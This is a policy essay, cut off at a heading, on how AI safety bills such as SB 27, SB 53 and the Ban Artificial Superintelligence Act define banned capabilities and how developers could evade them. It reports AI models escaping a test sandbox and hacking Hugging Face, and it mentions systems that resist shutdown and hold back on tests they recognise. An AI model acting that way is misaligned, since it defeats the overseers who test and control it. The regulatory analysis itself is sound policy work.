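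The first description compares a system with people, so it would cover a highly capable system that is harmless. The second concerns a particular kind of harm, so it could cover a system that is poor at most other things. Neither depends on the system's design or on how much compute was used to build it.

The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the bill prohibits systems that can subvert shutdown commands. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests that a developer could keep the rest of the model.

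The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Jacobs also described emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

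A limit on how fast AI models may improve needs a way to measure improvement. Percentage scores on tests are a poor measure because a one-point gain can be small or large. Going from 50 to 51 percent removes 2 percent of a model's mistakes, while going from 98 to 99 percent removes half. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2025 it estimated that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is almost elevenfold growth in two years. A limit of one doubling a year would reduce this to fourfold. But developers could obey it and still make their models improve faster at work that METR's tasks don't include.

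California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability". The text quoted in *On the proposed California SB 1047*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, covers the ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. This comparison excludes things that anyone could look up in a public library, which one participant had first taken "hazardous" to include. In a draft reproduced as *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer could avoid some duties if it could reasonably rule out that its model had such a capability or came close, allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications".

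SB 53, which became law in 2025, does not define "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators included them in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

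AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would amend SB 53 and again defines dangerous capability. It also defines recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build still better ones. Mowshowitz's commentary *RTFB* (2026) explains that the bill treats self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, and the state would place evaluators inside the largest companies. The bill therefore relies more on assessment and oversight than on prohibition.

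Self-improvement is hard to define because it is a matter of degree. Developers already use models to write code for the next model, and a definition has to separate that from something more alarming. Under OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025, a model reaches the highest level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The second test is fairly precise because it uses a number, but the company would have to wait months for the result.

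Two other California bills go further. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, Mowshowitz notes, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of the same package. SB 27 would let a state agency limit the speed of AI progress and set absolute limits on capability. The bill's supporters call this "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear. Under SB 27, the agency would specify that level. An agency can revise a definition more quickly than a legislature can, but until it publishes one, developers can't know what the limit will be.

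### Why substitution should not work

The best argument for banning a capability is that developers can't get round the ban by switching to a different design. If the new AI system could do the same things, it would be banned too. The ozone treaty, by contrast, named particular gases, so refrigerant makers could switch from CFCs to HCFCs.

1. The ban covers every system that has a certain capability, however its developer built it.
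2. A developer needs a system with that capability to produce the result that the ban is meant to prevent.
3. Therefore, the ban also covers any substitute that could produce that result.

The conclusion follows, but the second step is true only if the legislators chose the right capability. A ban on systems that match humans across many domains would not cover a model that was good only at designing viruses. Sanders and Casar presumably added their second description for this reason, although such a model might not meet that one either if it couldn't plan a takeover by itself.

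The first step fails if the law tests capability only in models that meet another criterion. AB 1 covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 27 uses the same threshold for a mandatory delay before developers may use a new model in AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but warn that a newly trained model below 10²⁵ FLOP could probably beat the older, larger models that had already completed a delay of several months. Because of the compute threshold, the developer could use the smaller model straight away, which is ordinary substitution.

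Even a ban without such a filter works only if somebody can define the capability precisely enough to recognise it, measure it and find it before it does harm. The capability also has to belong to a system that the ban covers, rather than to a combination of systems that are each legal.

### Do existing models count as superintelligence?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is aimed at future systems, but its first description may already fit the best models on sale because it doesn't specify which humans a system has to match. Current models almost certainly meet the description if the standard is an ordinary adult, since they write software, translate between dozens of languages, answer questions on most university subjects and prove new theorems. They don't meet it if the standard is the best specialist in nearly every field, because they still fall short of experienced researchers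 in some open-ended work.

The rest of the bill supports the stricter standard. Sanders and Casar would pause "advanced AI" separately, which would be odd if they thought advanced AI was already superintelligent. They would also have superintelligent systems destroyed, and they probably don't mean to destroy products that hundreds of millions of people use. But a court would start with the definition, and "a broad range of domains or tasks" is a much lower standard than nearly all domains or tasks.

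A developer could try to exploit the word "broad". The new agency might, for example, list 20 domains and treat a system as superintelligent if it matches human specialists in at least 15. A developer could then train a model that matches them in 14, including programming and biology, and leave it mediocre at law, music and accountancy. The model would be legal because it falls below the threshold, but it could do most of what worried the legislators.

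The phrase "can easily be modified" is meant to deal with this. If a week of further training would give the model its fifteenth domain, the ban already covers it. Some fine-tuning takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model, so some missing abilities can be added with little further training. The agency would have to decide how much compute a modification can take and still count as easy, and for whom. The original developer can retrain the whole model, while a customer who uses it through a website can change only its instructions and tools. If the company has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can retrain it.

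A broad reading of "easily" would cover many models that have never shown the banned ability, while a narrow one would let developers stop one easy step short of it. SB 1047's "reasonable margin for safety" was just as vague, but it made clear that the developer had to consider models that came close.

### A 90 percent ban on ARC-AGI-3

A numerical test would remove some of this vagueness, but the result depends on how the tester runs it. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by exploring them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1 percent. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup.

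Under a law that banned any system scoring 90 percent or more, GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal based on its score of 70.3 percent in the standard setup, but illegal based on its score of 100 percent in the adapted one. If the law didn't specify a setup, OpenAI could truthfully report the lower score, even though a regulator could truthfully cite the higher one.

Under Sanders and Casar's wording, the higher score should probably count, because OpenAI's model can reach it with just a different setup. The only doubt is whether changing the setup counts as modifying the system. American chip rules and the missile guidelines are also based on a product's best result.

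That approach is harder to apply to AI because there is no obvious best setup for testing a model. An engineer can calculate a missile's maximum range, but somebody can always try giving a model different tools or more time to think. A company could honestly test a model at 70 percent and sell it, then find that someone else had got it to 95 percent, making it illegal even though nobody had changed the model itself. A law could avoid this by giving official testers a fixed amount of time, money and compute, and banning any model that reached 90 percent within those limits. Developers would then know the rule in advance, but users with more resources could still get a permitted model past 90 percent.

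Tests can also understate a system's ability for many other reasons, including poor questions and systems that hold back when they recognise a test.

A fixed score can also become outdated quickly. A ban set at 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would have seemed a distant limit in March 2026, but eight months later it would have covered a leading commercial product.

### Kimi's missing hacking lessons

Developers can also lower a score by changing the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

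Moonshot removed the material to limit misuse, and no law required it. But if a ban had applied to models that scored 85 percent or more, the removal would have turned an illegal model into a legal one. If a model at 81 percent can't do the damage legislators feared, Moonshot would have fully complied. If it can, Moonshot would have circumvented the ban, whatever its motives.

The score alone can't settle which it is. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which sounds like a big improvement in safety. But an attacker can often try again. If every attempt had an independent 81 percent chance of success, two attempts would succeed with probability

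1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96

That is better than the unfiltered model did in one attempt. Some tasks are probably beyond the filtered model however often it tries, so the attempts aren't independent and the true figure is lower. Still, a model that scores 81 percent looks more like a slightly weaker version of the banned model than a harmless one.

Moonshot also published the model's weights in November. If another company could restore the missing knowledge with a little training, the model would count as one that "can easily be modified" and would be illegal under the Act despite the filtered data. Filtering would be more convincing if outsiders had tried to restore the ability and found that they needed a lot of training to do it. A regulator would want the results of that experiment at least as much as the 81 percent figure.

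### The case against defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners would define the banned AI by its consequences, to avoid having to measure its abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, but some proposals to ban it define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, which a corporate lawyer posted on LessWrong in September 2025, objects that such a rule can't apply until the damage is done, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

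The lawyer wanted the law to name "precursor capabilities" instead, the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. The lawyer's examples were autonomous replication (an AI copying itself to other computers without help), acquiring resources on a large scale, and systematic deception. Companies would face strict liability, meaning they could be held liable without proof of intent or carelessness. Similarly, European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if no one has broken in.

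One reader doubted that many proposals define AGI by outcome, since most of those he had seen limit chips or training compute. The lawyer agreed that the claim was too broad and applied mainly to advocacy.

The objection about timing also goes too far, because a law can forbid creating a risk of an outcome. Laws against drunk driving do this, so the police don't have to wait for a crash. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk works the same way, as does a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,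 a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

A definition like that lets the government act before the harm occurs, but only if it can prove that the harm is imminent. A model that could help design a biological weapon may pose no imminent risk until somebody is about to use it for that. The developer could accept every test result and still argue that disaster was not imminent. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now.

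Events in 2026 also gave the lawyer's view some support. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and got into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents, but its category for loss of control only covers cases that cause death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether the attack met the law's reporting threshold. AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours.

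The attack also exposed a problem with the lawyer's alternative, because a test that could reveal a dangerous capability before it does harm can itself lead to harm. The models escaped while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins during tests of their own models. Better isolation should make such incidents rarer.

A more basic problem with a ban on *developing* a capability is that nobody can test for the capability until it exists, so a developer can only find out that it has broken the law after doing so. Developers can reduce the risk by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping early, but a capability can grow a lot between two tests. Under strict liability, a developer would be guilty even if it stopped as soon as it knew. Legislators could instead forbid developers to continue training or deploy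 a model once a test comes back positive. This would be fairer, but it would give developers a reason to test less often.

### Precise precursors or loose definitions

A list of separate precursors has an advantage over a general term such as superintelligence, because nobody has to rank whole systems. A reader of the lawyer's post pointed out that if one system has abilities A and B, and another has A and C, neither is more capable overall unless somebody decides how much B is worth compared with C. Nobody has to make that comparison to apply a law that names C.

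The lawyer cited nuclear and missile limits as models of precision, but those mostly involve things that inspectors can weigh or calculate, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. "Systematic deception" cannot be measured this way, so it would need a test, which would have the same problems with setups and thresholds as ARC-AGI-3. The lawyer offered the precursors only as illustrations and did not propose numbers for them.

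Precise definitions can also fail to cover what causes harm. Another reader pointed to the American ban on assault weapons, which named models and features, including magazines that held more than ten rounds. He thought the limit on magazines made some sense, because a gunman has to stop to reload. But much of the rest of the ban depended on whether a rifle looked military, and some hunting rifles that stayed legal were more powerful than the banned ones.

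The opposite view is that the law routinely works with loose definitions. Courts, for example, decide what counts as murder or manslaughter without a numerical threshold. A lawyer made this argument in reply to TsviBT, a LessWrong writer who had asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI were really a problem.

The lawyer gave two reasons why AGI is different. First, society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but may not survive a wrong decision about a dangerous AI. Second, murderers go to prison, while a company that broke an AI ban might only pay a fine. Large companies employ lawyers to avoid tax legally, and the lawyer guessed that they get away with 80 percent of what tax law is meant to stop. An AI ban that companies could avoid that often would be a failure.

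The point about fines supports heavier penalties rather than sharper definitions, and the Sanders and Casar bill has prison sentences of up to 20 years. The tax example also isn't universal. A reader who works in Tokyo replied that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps the limits of its rules ambiguous and punishes companies that follow the text but defeat its purpose. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer doubted this would work in Europe and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

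The Japanese approach depends on companies trusting the officials, and it gives honest companies less warning. But it suggests that a loose definition can be harder to get round than a precise one if the enforcer is willing to use it. For an AI ban, the stakes make the case for a loose definition stronger than the lawyer allowed. A precise threshold fails completely if the drafters put it in the wrong place, and nobody yet knows where it should go. The case for precision is stronger where a mistake by officials would also do serious harm, for instance if they could imprison an engineer for building an ordinary chatbot.

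A third proposal in the same discussion was to reverse the definition, so that the law would treat every AI system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable, for example because its developer had trained it only on protein structures. One reader thought this an acceptable starting point. Another objected that by the same logic, a glass of tap water might count as a nuclear weapon until proven otherwise. The reply was that simple exemptions would cover nearly all such cases, since nothing that weighs less than a kilogram or is made of wood can be a nuclear bomb. Britain's ban on psychoactive substances works this way, with exemptions for coffee and alcohol. For AI, the exemptions would have to be just as easy to check. Limits on training data or model size are easier to check than claims about ability, so the exemptions would bring back the proxies that a capability ban was supposed to replace.

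### Capabilities that belong to no single system

A developer or customer might also assemble a banned capability from legal parts. For example, a law might ban any system that completes a three-stage task more than half the time. Three models, each good at a different stage, could each stay under that limit alone but exceed it when used together.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
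| Model A | 90% | 30% | 30% | 8% |
| Model B | 30% | 90% | 30% | 8% |
| Model C | 30% | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| All three, each on its best stage | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

(The last column multiplies the three stages, which assumes that success at one doesn't affect the others.)

AI models that are each far below a ban's capability limit can be well above it when combined. If three companies make the models and a customer connects them, none of the companies has built a banned system.

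Many copies of one model working together can also do things that a single copy can't, or can't do as quickly. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), said that "hundreds of AI agents coordinated" in the attack on Hugging Face. A test of a single agent might not have predicted the attack.

Legislators can address this by defining a system to include any collection of models and tools that work together. Holden Karnofsky's concept of a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", which a reader raised in the discussion on LessWrong, already covers such collections, because the process can be carried out by one AI or many. Sanders and Casar's summary uses "an artificial intelligence system" in the first description and "AI systems" in the second. The plural covers groups more naturally, but the difference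 could easily be an accident of drafting.

If a ban's definition also covers combinations of models, the person who connects the three models is responsible for building a banned system. That person may be a customer who has no means of testing it. The companies can't test every combination either, because some include products they have never seen. A ban could reasonably require a company to test groups of its own models and leave unusual combinations to the people who make them, but officials would then have to monitor far more people than the handful of leading developers.

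### What companies do when a model reaches the threshold

AI companies already have capability thresholds in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, the highest level in each category is "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

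A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the next level up, "Critical", also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute supported that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The test conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

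OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. Its framework permits a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so the release does not by itself breach the framework. The company's highest threshold therefore sets a condition rather than a ban, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "Medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "High" or lower. The 2025 version instead required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old scores already took account of safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that its other policies dealt with it. It said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk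 system without comparable protection, but would first publicly acknowledge the change and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Three months after the 2025 version came out, OpenAI treated a product as High risk for the first time, in biology.

Anthropic has revised its thresholds more openly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, made autonomous replication one trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" instead, which prompts further testing and preparation but doesn't automatically change the safeguards. A year later, the lawyer on LessWrong suggested autonomous replication as a possible bright line for a legal ban.

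Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, reached when a model can fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests for this had become too easy for the model. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their opinion is relevant evidence, but they all worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and a court would be unlikely to accept such a survey as a measurement.

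That same month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It gave three main reasons: tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help from the rest of the industry. The first reason should seriously concern anyone drafting a capability ban, because Anthropic had written the thresholds itself and had full access to the models. The other two are reasons to replace company policies with law.

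These revisions are only weak evidence of how developers would behave under a ban, because a company that can rewrite a threshold doesn't need to find a gap in it. But the revisions do suggest that the pressure to adjust a limit is greatest when a valuable product is about to cross it. Companies and their customers would put the same pressure on legislators.

Anthropic has since adopted a limit that doesn't require anyone to measure ability. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation and steps the company was taking voluntarily in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, one step is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Inspectors could check a date much more easily than a capability, though they would still have to decide what counts as helping.

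## Which developers and activities a ban covers

A waiting period like Anthropic's slows a company only if the law covers both the company and the work it is doing. Legislators could define a dangerous AI system perfectly and still write a ban that doesn't cover the developers most likely to build one.

### Two tests in SB 53

California's SB 53 classifies companies by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that includes later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

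California's SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only large developers face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Legislators included the revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. To satisfy opponents who wanted a narrower law, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to another Assembly analysis. They also removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law by regulation, so changing either threshold now requires a new statute.

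New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, originally covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought in California's $500 million revenue test. Some differences remain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois has a similar framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

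### Staying small, and growing into the law

Revenue is easy to audit, but it doesn't measure what a company builds. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A company like that could train the most powerful model in the world and still not be a large developer under SB 53, though New York's original spending test would have covered it.

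A company can't escape SB 53 by moving its research into a subsidiary, because the law counts the revenue of companies under common control together. But an investor with a minority stake usually doesn't control the company it invests in, so a laboratory funded by a large technology company could stay below the law's revenue threshold if it sold very little itself.

Good evidence from outside AI shows that firms respond to such thresholds. French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that far more firms had 49 employees than 50. Later work with payroll records suggested that many of the firms at 49 were really larger and had under-reported their staff, which is breaking the rule rather than getting round it. An AI company has much less reason to hold its revenue at $499 million, because SB 53's paperwork costs far less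 than the lost sales, but it would have more reason if crossing the threshold limited its research.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that a fixed compute line will sweep in small firms as computing gets cheaper. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an H100 chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

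or about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million. If the price of an operation fell by a third every year, the same run would cost about $18 million after five years, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, the earlier California bill, arguing that it would hurt start-ups. The firm has a financial interest in the matter because it owns stakes in OpenAI and many AI start-ups. The falling cost of compute gives its argument some independent support, but mainly against a law with no revenue or spending test. Governor Newsom raised the opposite concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

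### Models that never leave the company

Many AI rules start to apply when a company releases a model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report on a new model when it makes the model available to others. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply mainly to companies that place a model on the European market. Release is a convenient trigger because it is public and has a date.

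A company can run a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. They included one that OpenAI had not yet released, and OpenAI had switched off their safety filters. The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted by the California State Assembly.

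SB 53's duty to report incidents covers unreleased models. But it leaves out most incidents in which nobody is hurt and, according to KQED, expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since said that OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they got access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

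A trigger based on release leaves a larger gap in a ban meant to slow AI development. If a law only forbade selling a model that can do the work of an AI researcher, a developer could keep the model, run thousands of copies of it, and use them to design a successor. The developer would be obeying the law while producing the acceleration the law was meant to prevent. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state, but it doesn't limit that use.

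### The cap and the wait in SB 27

On 7 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit what happens inside a company. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027.

One rule would cap the share of its compute that a company may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. A second rule would impose a waiting period after a model's weights last changed. During that period, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or its output to make material improvements to the design or training of frontier models. Any change to the weights would restart the waiting period, so a company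 couldn't wait it out with an early version and then swap in a better one.

The bill still leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both every quarter, Focal News reports. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing limits.

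A cap on the share of compute a company can use for research lets that research grow as the company adds chips. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes its models more capable. If it had 100,000 identical chips, a 20 percent cap would cut its research from 64,000 chips to 20,000. But if the company later grew to 300,000 chips, it could use 60,000 of them for research, nearly as many as before the cap. The Kigali Amendment avoids this by setting each country's limit as a percentage of a fixed baseline.

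The company would still be well behind where it would have been without a cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate in the blog version of their proposal (2026) that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. SB 27 would start three months after that date, and nobody knows yet whether its cap would be as strict.

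### How a developer could stay outside SB 27

Lifland and colleagues describe several ways round SB 27, although they support it and have advised one of its sponsors. They therefore have no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults.

Lifland and colleagues object mainly to the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which lets a company avoid the waiting period by using a new, smaller model. The exemption could also undermine the cap, because if a company ran its experiments on small models and used other small models as research agents, that work might not count towards the cap at all. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

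They also object that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. The choice matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 A100 chips and uses half of them for research with 16-bit numbers and half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers. At 312 and 624 trillion operations a second, a raw count puts the research share at

(500 × 312) ÷ (500 × 312 + 500 × 624) ≈ 33%

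although research occupies half the chips. American export rules avoid this distortion by multiplying operations by the length of the numbers. A developer with several kinds of chip has even more freedom, because it can also choose which chips to assign to research.

Dean and Larsen would instead count chip-hours, convert them into a single unit such as hours on an H100, and publish the conversion rates. They concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. They also admit it is hard to separate research that makes models more capable from other research. Some safety experiments also improve a model's abilities, and a company can train on the answers its models generate for customers. A company under a cap would have an incentive to relabel such work.

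### A worked example of the spending test

SB 27's two limits apply only to a "very large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay. According to Lifland and colleagues, only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion.

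A company that spends $2.4 billion a year on AI research could move $600 million worth of its experiments to models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Research on smaller models | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Covered by SB 27? | Yes | No |

The company spends as much as before, but SB 27 no longer covers it. The cap and the waiting period apply only to companies that meet the definition, so neither restricts even its largest models. At the rental price above, the remaining $900 million would buy enough compute for six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

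How well this works would depend on how much the company learns from small models. Researchers routinely test ideas on small models before a large run, so a company could shift some of its work with little loss. But the biggest companies would find it very hard to shift enough. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research in 2024, and bringing the part that counts under $1 billion would mean giving up most of its work on large models. The spending test is therefore more likely to miss companies just behind the leaders. Focal News reports that Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he didn't name, so a sixth might not be covered even if it did nothing to avoid the bill.

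### Outsourced research

A start-up could rent a leading company's newest model on the day of its release and use it for AI research. The waiting period wouldn't apply, because the start-up isn't a very large developer and the model's owner is only serving a customer. The compute wouldn't count towards the owner's cap either. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the results would reach the leading company, which could buy them, buy the start-up or read its papers.

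A company that set up a start-up for this purpose would take an obvious legal risk. The harder case is an independent start-up that does the research because it hopes to sell it. The leading company would then get research done by a model that it can't use for research itself, even though nobody planned to evade the ban.

SB 53 and New York's law also place duties only on developers. CSIS points out that SB 1047 would have covered companies that supply compute too. Suppliers are better placed than a developer's accountants to notice that a small customer is using a very large number of chips.

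Enforcement would start slowly even for companies that SB 27 clearly covers. Independent checks of their compute reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to do its own audits before then.

### The case for the bill and its exemptions

Supporters argue that companies won't slow down on their own. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said at the launch that developers know their work could be catastrophic but "face so much pressure to stomp on the gas". If he is right, a rule that binds all the leading companies at once would relieve some of that pressure. It would also make a gap in coverage more harmful, because a company that the rule narrowly missed could keep developing AI at full speed while its competitors obeyed.

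Supporters also think time is short. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project is one of the bill's sponsors, told his followers that full self-improvement could begin in 2027. Woodside is campaigning for the bill, so the backing of some employees at companies it would restrict is a little more persuasive. Mowshowitz names several at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though one had only heard about the bills, and another OpenAI employee had doubts about capping a share of compute.

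Mowshowitz also rejects the complaint that such bills favour the big laboratories, since the main restrictions would hold those laboratories back. Exempting small companies makes sense for the same reason, as they have less money for accountants and evaluators. Becker says that the cost of independent evaluation is still unknown. Newsom's advisers would cover more developers than SB 27 does. Their November recommendations included baseline safety standards for all AI developers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

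Exempting small *models* is harder to justify. The billion-dollar test already leaves a start-up that spends $50 million a year outside SB 27, so the exemption for models under 10²⁵ FLOP mostly helps large companies. Its one sensible effect is to leave out research on small specialised models, such as those that steer cars, but legislators could protect that research by exempting specialised models directly. They have time, since the legislature has not yet considered the bill and only starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027.

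### Moving out of California

A limit on research gives developers more reason to relocate than a limit on sales does, though relocation is not among the AI Futures Project's main objections. A state can ban sales of a product wherever its manufacturer is based. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

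SB 27 restricts how a company divides its computing power, much of which is already in other states, including Texas and Tennessee. If a company moved its headquarters and researchers out of California too, the state would have to argue that the company's sales to Californians allow it to limit research done entirely elsewhere. The pork case would support that argument, but it concerned a condition on the product being sold, and a court might treat a cap on research differently.

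Moving would also be expensive, since many of the engineers live in California and might not follow. Companies may prefer to lobby for a federal law that overrides the state's. Newsweek reports that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it.

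## Clauses against circumvention and what they cost

California's legislators can still close the gaps in SB 27 before they vote. Once a ban is in force, changing it gets harder, because developers have planned around the text and some will fight any change. Some drafters therefore include a quick way to revise what the ban covers. Others add a general clause against circumvention and leave the courts to decide what counts as circumvention.

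### Tightening the ozone treaty's list

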